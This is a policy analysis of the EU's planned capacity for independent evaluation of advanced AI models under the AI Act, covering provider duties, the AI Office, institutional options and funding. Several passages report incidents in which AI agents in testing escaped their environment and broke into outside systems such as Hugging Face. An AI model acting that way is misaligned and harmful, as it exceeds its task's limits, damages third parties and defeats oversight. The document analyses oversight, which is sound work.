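# An EU capacity for third-party evaluation of advanced AI models

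## The EU rules for the most powerful AI models and who checks them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The developers of the most powerful of these models must test them for dangers to the public, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, checks whether they do. In July 2026 the Commission said it would support an "EU evaluation capacity", a body or group of bodies that would start work in 2027 and test advanced models independently of their developers. The case for such a body depends on how the current rules divide testing between developers, outsiders and the regulator.

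### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The Act distinguishes a model from the product built around it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model becomes an "AI system" once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A model counts as a general-purpose AI model if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The full definition is in *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law. As a rough test, the Commission uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. The threshold in the *General FAQ* is 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language, images or video, though there can be exceptions.

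A much smaller group of models carries the label "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The Commission's list of these risks, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), includes loss of control, cyber offence, threats to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. In July 2026, two OpenAI models running autonomously compromised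 the AI development platform Hugging Face. Experts quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) saw the incident as an example of two of the listed risks, loss of control and cyberattack.

In principle, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", the term used in the European Commission's *Article 51* for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends. Only a handful of companies developed models of this class when the European Commission explained the threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

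Compute is still only a proxy for capability. If a model crosses the threshold without being among the most advanced, its provider can contest the classification. If a model stays below the threshold but is just as capable, for instance because its developers found a more efficient way to train it, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the dataset and the number of registered end users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission notes that autonomy and the ability to use tools can also be decisive. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes it obsolete, though it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of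 July 2026.

Suppose that an American company is training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell access to it in Europe. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. In the notification it may argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying once the company learns of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed argument does not delay them. Most of the evidence for such an argument would presumably come from the company's own tests.

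### What the provider must do

The company in the example is the "provider", which the Act defines as anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). This includes companies based outside the EU. An open-source licence can reduce a provider's duties for ordinary models, but not for models with systemic risk. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at an adaptation that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

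Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. As the European Commission lists them, none of these four duties requires a tester from outside the company.

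These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office worked with companies informally and promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

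### The Code of Practice and its gaps

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice explains what counts as a sufficient evaluation or an adequate mitigation. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this takes less work and gives more legal certainty than any other way of proving compliance.

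The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to testing, applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its general approach to managing systemic risk, and a Model Report, which describes for the AI Office how it assessed and reduced the risks of a particular model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a signatory must assign within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must also provide staff, money, information and computing power for these responsibilities. The same chapter sets out when a signatory must bring in external evaluators.

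Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, fewer than the 26 or so that Euronews (2025) reported at the start. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is enough to count it as a signatory here.

Meta and Chinese developers are the main companies that have not signed the Code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). TechInformed found no Chinese developers on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek was still missing a year later. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies that the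 AI Office will monitor.

Companies that do not sign the code must still meet any duties they have under Article 55. Meta and DeepSeek, which have not signed, must show by other adequate means that they comply with any duties the Act places on their models, and the Commission judges whether those means suffice. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information than signatories (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission has no agreed template for what non-signatories should send, which makes their evidence harder to compare with that of other companies.

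### The AI Office and its scientific advisers

The AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. It has exclusive authority over these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A national regulator that needs a provider's technical documentation must get it through the AI Office.

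In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The current staff also oversee some AI systems as well as models, so the headcount overstates the effort available for checking the most powerful models. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his remit includes model testing and evaluation.

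Outside expertise comes from the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's field covers general-purpose models, systemic risks, classification and evaluation methods. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each country in the EU and the associated EFTA and EEA group has one to three seats. At least 80% of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most twelve seats for the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain. Ten members belong to the European research network ELLIS (2026). All members must be free of conflicts of interest with AI providers and publish a declaration of interests.

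The Panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. Its members can also evaluate models themselves if the Commission appoints them to. The Panel's sixty advisers bring judgement about methods, but a full test of a frontier model also takes engineers, computing power and secure premises.

### Three ways of testing the same model

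The American company described earlier has finished its model and is a month from releasing it. One open question is whether the model could break into well-defended computer networks.

The company starts the evaluation, because Article 55 places the duty on it, and pays for the work. Its own staff test the model first, giving it hacking exercises, trying to talk it out of its refusals and writing up what they find. Management can see all of this work, while the AI Office sees what the company hands over, which is technical documentation on request and, if the company signed the safety chapter, the Model Report.

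An external evaluator, an organisation independent of the provider, might then test the same thing. Before release, this normally happens at the company's invitation, since outsiders cannot access the model without its consent. The evaluator may charge the company a fee or rely on grants or public money. It reports to the company, and how much the AI Office or the public learns depends on their agreement and on what the company includes in its Model Report. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can also test it without permission, but only in the version customers get. That version has its safeguards switched on, so testing it is a poor way to find out what the model could do if someone removed them.

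The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may do this if the provider's documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf and can demand access through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model) or by further technical means, including source code. The company must comply or risk a fine.

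Article 92 does not require the provider to pay a fee, so the EU budget presumably covers the cost of an evaluation. The Commission has already put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, including one part on testing agents. Evaluation results go directly to the Commission, which has no duty under Article 92 to publish them. The detailed procedure is new, set out in a Commission implementing regulation dated 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen.

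In the example, a regulatory evaluation might well come too late to affect the release. Article 92 does not require a company to wait for the AI Office before releasing a model, and the Act has no equivalent of the approval that a medicine needs before sale. It is unclear how early the Office could use its power to evaluate, because the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the weeks before release, when the company could still easily change the model in response to a finding, the Office depends mainly on tests by the company and by any outsiders it has given access.

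A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to make the model fail, and writes the report. It also stands to lose money if a bad result delays the release. A regulator that sees only the company's report cannot tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the tests were weak.

The AI Office appears to be aware of this. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, which covered independent external evaluations among other subjects. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Asking companies about outside evaluations is much easier than running one. In May 2026 Christoph called the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and the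 pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess them "thinner still".

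## Setting the mandate: what the Commission has promised to build

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2026) 577), a policy paper of 7 July 2026, the European Commission undertakes to "launch a dedicated call for the establishment of an EU evaluation capacity", which "must include cybersecurity". The promise appears in Section 2.2, which covers testing models before release, and again as Key Action 1 of nine, listed with the year 2027. It takes up about one of the paper's twelve pages. Most of the paper concerns defence against AI-assisted hacking, for instance by repairing software faster and funding European security firms.

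This wording leaves the Commission a good deal of room. A "call" is the EU's term for a public invitation to apply for a grant or a contract, so someone other than the Commission would presumably run all or most of the capacity. Key Action 1 commits the Commission only to "support the establishment" of the capacity, and in a web summary the European Commission (2026) writes that it "will help establish" it. The date is also loose. Key Action 1 gives 2027 as the year of the Commission's support, but the press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026), gives it as the year the capacity should be operational. If the winner of the call signed its contract in December 2027 and started testing in 2028, the Commission would have met the key action but missed the date in its press release.

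### Why the Commission wants evaluators in Europe

The European Commission argues that external evaluation is becoming best practice for frontier AI, as it already is in other risky industries, and that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It considers it "a matter of urgency" to have some of this expertise and the supporting infrastructure inside the EU. The plan does not name or count the evaluators, but the claim that most are outside the EU is plausible. The best-known public example is the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) notes that the institute examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos when most European organisations had no access to the model.

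The AI Office needs evaluators that are independent of the provider, but an evaluator in London can be as independent as one in Lisbon. Having evaluators in the EU would give the AI Office people to consult and recruit, and would make the EU less dependent on the priorities of foreign institutes. It would not by itself secure access to American models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still waiting to test Mythos in July 2026, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026).

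### Five tasks

The European Commission gives the capacity five tasks, set out across two paragraphs and their footnotes. It is to evaluate what models can do, evaluate providers' safeguards, help providers comply with the rules, support the AI Office and give early warning of new risks.

Evaluating a model's capabilities and evaluating its safeguards require different tests. For hacking, a capability test measures how far the model can get into a well-defended network without safeguards. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and access limits stop a user who wants help with hacking. A provider needs both results, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model without any. The Commission expects the findings to inform the provider's risk management, so the provider would be the first to act on them.

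In a footnote, the European Commission limits the third task, help with compliance, to evaluations. The capacity could test a model for a signatory of the Code of Practice that needs an external evaluator, and the signatory could then use the report as evidence. The capacity would not, for example, write a company's Safety and Security Framework or advise it on copyright.

Support for the AI Office would work mostly through the same reports. The plan describes the capacity as "a European choice for third-party evaluations", and a footnote explains how this helps the regulator. The Code requires signatories to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, and to send any available external reports to the AI Office with the Model Report. The capacity's findings would therefore reach the Office through the provider, and the plan does not describe a direct channel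 between the two bodies. This link is weaker than the phrase "support the Commission's regulatory activities" suggests. If the capacity tested a model for Meta, which has not signed the Code, the Office might have to ask for the report.

The fifth task is early warning in cybersecurity "but also in biotech and other areas". It is the vaguest of the five, since the plan does not specify who would receive warnings, what would trigger one or how to handle confidential findings. For example, the capacity might test an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and find that the model gives useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous. Unless the agreement allows the capacity to alert the AI Office, the warning may go no further than the company. The plan gives the capacity no power comparable to the Scientific Panel's legal power to send alerts.

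### What the capacity will not do

The European Commission states in another footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". In EU product law, such a body checks a product against the legal requirements, and manufacturers of some products cannot sell them without its certificate. A provider could show a good report from the capacity to the AI Office as evidence, but the Office could still disagree. After a bad report, only the Commission could keep the model off the market, by using its powers under the AI Act to have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission could also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

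The plan also creates no new legal duty. It is a communication, a document in which the Commission announces what it intends to do, and it does not bind companies. The plan explicitly rules out "new obligations for providers" only for a related project, guidance on how providers can give European organisations access to AI tools for cyber defence. ABC Color nevertheless reported that technology companies would have to grant access under the EU's criteria. The plan does not explicitly rule out new obligations for the capacity, but it does not need to, because a provider breaks no rule by having nothing to do with it.

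The plan does not support several accounts that make the capacity sound like a test models must pass before sale. ECO described a body responsible for evaluating models before deployment and referred to evaluation by European authorities. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the plan under "testing requirement". The security blog Breached.company described an evaluation capacity "with market access as leverage".

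Under Article 55, providers are responsible for the compulsory evaluation of their advanced models, and the Commission's planned capacity would only add one more external evaluator to choose from. The Commission's press release probably contributed to the misreading that the capacity would carry out the compulsory evaluation. In the press release, the Commission writes that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market, then announces the capacity in the next sentence.

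### Two other EU testing projects

The same plan includes a secure testing platform that is easy to confuse with the evaluation capacity. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to develop it by the end of 2026 under Key Action 3. According to the Commission, operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities would use the platform to test how well AI models perform in cyber defence. They would supply their own access keys and tools, cover their own costs and be responsible for their methods. ENISA would control access, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre, and collect the results. Some tests would run in "cyber ranges", simulated networks where failed experiments do no harm.

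A company that runs a power grid might use the platform to see whether a model finds flaws in its control software faster than its own engineers do. The evaluation capacity would test whether the same model could help an outsider exploit those flaws, and whether the provider's safeguards would prevent it. The Commission says that the two kinds of testing need different skills and resources, and that the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. The platform and the evaluation capacity could presumably still share equipment, since a simulated power grid is useful for testing both attack and defence.

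The AI Office has also hired its own technical help. In November 2026 ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone would form a consortium with France's national testing laboratory, LNE, under Capgemini's lead. The consortium will model the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments at the Office's request. This is a service contract for the regulator, separate from the promised capacity. ITPro suggested that the contract could lead to mandatory technical audits before release, but neither the contract nor the Action Plan provides the legal basis this would need.

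### Cybersecurity alone or all systemic risks

The plan requires the capacity to test for cyber risks and leaves the rest of its scope to the call. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential* reported a capacity to evaluate models "for cybersecurity", which is narrower than the plan's wording, since "must include" sets only a minimum. In the footnotes, the European Commission also writes that the capacity will focus on systemic risk, without limiting this to cyberattacks, and names biology as another field in which more capable models could endanger the public. Even so, a body that tests only for cyber risks would meet the one firm condition in Key Action 1.

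A narrow mandate would be quicker to carry out. The Commission believes that Europe could lead in this field because it already has first-rate cybersecurity specialists. Hacking tests are also relatively easy to score, since a model either gets into the simulated network or does not. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon takes different experts and much stricter handling of the results. With a target date of 2027, it would be reasonable to start with cybersecurity, where people and methods are easiest to find.

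But providers must assess every systemic risk. If the European capacity covered only one, companies would still depend on evaluators abroad for the others, and the Commission wants to reduce that dependence. The risks also overlap. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts how the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an OpenAI test of how well its models exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A cyber evaluation measures the skill that made this possible, but checking whether a model stays within the limits of its task falls under loss of control and requires other tests. The wider mandate therefore seems better, as long as the call lets the capacity begin with cybersecurity and sets dates for adding the other risks.

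### Before release or throughout a model's life

The plan leans towards evaluating models before release. The heading of section 2.2 refers to "pre-release" evaluation, and the European Commission again stresses evaluation before models reach the EU market in its online summary. This is practical because a company can act on a finding most easily before release.

There is also a legal argument for a capacity that works with the provider's consent, because it could examine a model at a stage when the regulator has no clear right to do so. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act's rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. Even that exception is disputed, and according to Hardwareluxx, experts consider the Act inapplicable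 to the July incidents.

A single test before release goes out of date quickly, however, because providers update their models, connect them to new tools and adjust the safeguards, and users find new ways around them. Some risks also arise before outside testing usually begins. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. An evaluator who gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks would probably have missed all three.

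The AI Office is considering a more continuous approach called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the European Commission invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The Office asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and suggests that it might cover, for example, models that a company uses only internally. Hungary has gone further, proposing to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) mentions this proposal and argues that the Office also needs to know about decisions such as when a company stops testing and what it accepts as a conclusive result. Those decisions are hard to reconstruct from a short test of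 the finished model.

It is an open question whether the capacity would embed any staff at AI companies. Staff who spend months at one company cannot test another company's model during that time, so a small new body would have to choose between following a few providers closely and testing many models briefly. A sensible minimum would be to test each model before release and again after any major change to the model or its safeguards.

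### Working for providers, the regulator or both

The plan promises help to both providers and the AI Office without giving either priority. If providers are the main clients, the capacity can examine models before release, and providers can act on its findings at once. The Code also gives signatories a reason to use the capacity. But a provider would presumably decide whether, when and for which risks to involve it, and could go to another evaluator if it expected an easier test.

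If the AI Office is the main client, it can choose which model to test and what to test it for, and use its power under Article 92 to demand access. Companies might then share less voluntarily, knowing that the evaluators also collect evidence for possible fines. Serving both the AI Office and companies would make better use of scarce staff, because a hacking test built for one client also works for the other. But it would create conflicts of interest, which the capacity's independence rules would have to address.

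Providers currently seem likely to be the main clients. The plan describes a route through their Model Reports, and the AI Office has the Capgemini consortium for its own assessments. The Office's work on standards for evaluators has the same focus. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought advice on organisations that evaluate models under the Code. If the Commission wants the regulator to get more than better reports from companies, it could write that into the call for the capacity. For example, it could require the capacity to reserve part of its time for the AI Office, or to send each report to the Office and the provider on the same day.

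### How far the call has come

No text of the promised call could be found as of December 2026, so the EU funding programme, budget, application deadline and eligibility rules are unknown. ECO asked the Commission for details in July but had not received a reply when it published its article. The Action Plan gives no amount for the capacity, although it does for other projects, such as €200 million for research and development in AI and cybersecurity.

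The funding calls that have opened since July appear to serve other purposes. On 1 September the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, an EU body that funds security technology, opened a call worth up to €96 million. ECCC (2026) lists AI-based security tools as the first topic. On 17 November the Commission opened two calls with twelve topics under Horizon Europe, its research programme. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* puts their total at €297 million, including €107 million for four AI topics. These topics include frontier AI with "safety by design", but the announcement does not mention an evaluation capacity. An earlier Horizon call, now closed, came closer. According to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital funding, it sought tools and benchmarks for assessing general-purpose models. Such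 projects can supply methods but do not create a permanent testing body.

Digital Europe, which funds the use of digital technology, seems a more natural source of money, and it has further AI calls due in 2027. Its main work programme already runs to the end of that year. In August 2026 the European Commission's list still dated the latest amendment to March 2026, four months before the Action Plan, so adding a topic specifically for the capacity would probably require a new amendment.

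Work on the promised criteria for external evaluators has moved faster. The AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. In October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal includes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change, but it gives applicants for the capacity a rough idea of the standard they will have to meet.

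They have little time to prepare. The November Horizon calls stay open for four months. On the same timetable, a call that opened in January 2027 would close in May. The Commission would then have to pick a winner and sign a contract, and the winner would have to secure computing power, premises and access to models. An organisation that already employs evaluators could perhaps start testing before the end of 2027, but a newly founded one would probably need longer.

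## Choosing a legal form, staff and budget

The European Commission has not specified what kind of organisation the capacity will be. In the Action Plan, it says it wants the capacity to build on evaluation know-how in the member states and wants a "competitive ecosystem" of evaluators. Both aims suggest that existing organisations would apply for the money, alone or together.

The choice of legal form affects the start date and determines who employs the testers, what they earn, who can read their findings and what happens when the first funding runs out. A provider deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will care about most of these.

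### A team inside the Commission

The Commission could set up its own team without a new law. It did something similar in April 2023, when it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency at the Joint Research Centre in Seville. The centre's researchers help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by studying how the platforms' algorithms work. The Joint Research Centre already runs a testing platform too, which the Commission may upgrade for the separate project on AI in cyber defence.

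An in-house team would last, and it could pass findings to the AI Office without a contract or a confidentiality waiver. The Commission has rules for classified information. The EU's freedom-of-information law covers the Commission's documents, but has exceptions for commercial interests and public security.

Such a team would not be independent of the regulator. A provider that invited it to test a model before release would be inviting colleagues of the people who can fine the provider. The AI Office would then have to judge a Model Report that rested partly on the Commission's work. If the team had missed a dangerous capability, the Office would have to fault another part of the Commission to fault the provider. This matters less for regulatory evaluations, where the Commission is supposed to be in charge, but it seems serious enough to rule the form out for tests that providers request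 voluntarily.

Pay is another obstacle, and the AI Office has already run into it. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Croatian news site tportal. One of its specialists, Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two members of the Office moved to the UK AI Security Institute during 2025. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, told Transformer that the institute can work like a start-up within government because it is free from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. A new team at the Joint Research Centre would hire under the same EU staff rules as the AI Office.

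### A new EU agency

An EU agency would be the most durable form. It has its own legal personality, director and budget, and the law that creates it protects it from being dropped in the next funding round. It would also be the slowest to set up, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on that law.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority shows how long it takes to set up an agency. The Commission proposed it in July 2021, the legislators adopted the law in 2024, and the authority began work in mid-2025. It will not start directly supervising selected financial firms until 2028. On the same timetable, an evaluation agency that the Commission proposed in early 2027 would begin work in early 2031.

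Giving the job to ENISA would avoid having to find a seat and a director. But ENISA's field is cybersecurity, so covering biological risks or loss of control would presumably require changing its legal mandate. Agencies also generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, so the pay problem would remain. An agency could take over a testing body that has proved useful, but it cannot set one up in 2027.

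### Contractors hired by the AI Office

The AI Office already uses contractors, so contracting is the form with the best evidence. In July 2025 it opened a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, with bids due by 25 August. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the money comes from Digital Europe, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total as €9,080,000.

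The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, subtitled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", splits the work into six lots, or separate contracts. Five of them each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks

The contractors for these five lots have similar tasks, though the amount of work differs. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to identify how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They then build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, and brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

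The Office can order more complex evaluations when it needs them. The European Commission gives the examples of red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

The contractor for the sixth lot provides shared resources: software, cloud computing support, and a method for testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

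The consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and the French laboratory LNE has been selected for the work on cyber risks, as Hancock (2026) reported for Dow Jones on 5 November in *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen*. Its tasks match the second lot in the list almost exactly. Neither Hancock nor ITPro gives the contract's value or term. If the tender were split evenly, each lot would receive about €1.5 million, enough to pay ten specialists €150,000 each for one year.

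News of Capgemini's selection came more than 14 months after the deadline for bids, though the parties may have signed earlier. If the call for the planned capacity closed in May 2027 and selection took as long, the winner would not start work until July 2028.

The case for using private firms, as ITPro describes it, is that they can work with LNE to build and update professional hacking tests faster than state bodies could alone. That is plausible for cybersecurity, where consultancies already employ people to break into clients' networks. It is less obvious for biological risks, where much of the expertise is in universities and government laboratories.

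These contractors would still be a poor substitute for the capacity, because they work for the AI Office. Suppose Mistral AI, a French developer, wants an outside test of a model it plans to release in two months. The capacity could accept the request, and Mistral could change the model in response to the findings. The Capgemini consortium tests only what the Office asks it to, and its results go to the Commission, which might use them against Mistral.

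The private tests are kept secret because a provider that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But if the capacity cannot use them, it will have to build its own hacking tests, and the EU will pay for similar work twice. The Commission could share some of the tests with the capacity under strict confidentiality and keep the rest for its own checks.

A contract is also a weak basis for a lasting institution. When it ends, the firm can assign its specialists to other clients, and the Commission loses their experience. The Commission keeps the software and written procedures if the contract provides for this.

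### A consortium or a network of national institutes

A grant-funded consortium best fits the word "call". Digital Europe has funded similar consortia since 2023, when four began building Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI in farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities. Developers use these facilities voluntarily to test their products in realistic conditions. The grants run for about five years. The EU can therefore fund testing centres across several countries without passing a new law for them.

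Digital Europe grants usually cover only half of a project's costs. For the farming and healthcare facilities, national governments and the partners make up much of the difference. For tests of frontier models, the other half would most obviously come from fees paid by companies that want their models tested. A full-cost grant or a service contract would avoid the need for these fees but would cost the EU twice as much.

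Consortia have other weaknesses. Each partner employs its own staff, so a university may pay a hacking expert far less than a security company would. A provider must also trust every partner that handles its model. Ten partners in eight countries could have ten sets of computers to secure and several national confidentiality laws to follow.

A network of national institutes would have the same problem on a larger scale, though government bodies have an advantage in handling state secrets. France used this model domestically in early 2025, when it created INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, by linking four public bodies, including LNE, without founding a new legal entity. This approach is quick and uses existing staff with security clearances. At EU level it would leave gaps, because many member states have no comparable institute. A government may also be reluctant to see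 its national champion fail a test.

The field is already crowded. LNE, for example, belongs to INESIA and to the consortium that works for the AI Office, and would be a natural applicant for the capacity. If it joined, the same laboratory could test a model for the provider and later for the regulator. The call would need a rule for such cases, for instance that nobody may check their own earlier work.

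The table compares the five forms. The entries are judgements based on these cases, since no EU body of this kind exists yet.

| Form | Testing by the end of 2027 | Independence | Pay | Secrets | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the Commission or its Joint Research Centre | Feasible | From providers, but not from the regulator | EU staff rules | Existing rules and systems, but the regulator is in the same house | Long |
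| New EU agency | Not feasible | Own director, with the Commission and member states on the board | EU staff rules | Good once built | Longest |
| Grant-funded consortium | Feasible if the members already employ evaluators | Depends on the members and on who pays the rest of the costs | Each member decides | Harder with every added partner | Three to five years, then a new grant |
| Contractors hired by the AI Office | Feasible, though selection can take over a year | Work for the regulator and may also have AI companies as clients | Market rates | Depends on the contract and the firm | Until the contract ends |
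| Network of national institutes | Feasible in some countries | From providers, less so from national governments | National public-sector pay | Security clearances, but many sites | As long as governments pay |

A consortium seems the best choice for 2027, provided one member runs it. That member should employ the core team, keep all confidential material at one site and sign the agreements with providers. The other members could lend specialists or supply tests without seeing the model. This would give up some of the geographic balance that EU projects usually aim for, but a provider would have only one organisation to vet.

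The weakness of this arrangement is that it may not last. The EU's seven-year budget ends in December 2027, so a second grant would have to come from the next one. Funding can also be cut within a budget period. The Digital Europe work programme for 2025–2027 (European Commission, 2026) records that an October 2025 amendment cut several projects and cancelled two strands of work to free money for new digital priorities. The capacity could gain money from a similar amendment in 2027 and lose it in a later one. Evaluators with permanent jobs elsewhere will weigh this uncertainty before applying.

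### A standards taskforce and other proposals

Some earlier proposals for EU institutions dealt with the quality of tests rather than who runs them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposed a vetted group of independent researchers who would write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. It noted that no common standards existed at the time, even though the AI Act was about to attach legal consequences to evaluation results.

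They wanted evaluations to meet four conditions. A result should be true of the model as tested, not an accident of how someone phrased the questions. It should also give some evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Other testers should be able to reproduce it. And another organisation should be able to run the test on its own computers without weeks of engineering.

Paskov and colleagues identified two bodies that could host the Taskforce. The first is the Scientific Panel, whose legal tasks include developing methods for evaluating general-purpose models. The second is the Advisory Forum, which the AI Act created to give the Commission technical advice and which can set up subgroups. The European standards organisation CEN has a permanent seat on the Forum, which would connect the Taskforce to international standards. Using either body would be quicker than founding a new one.

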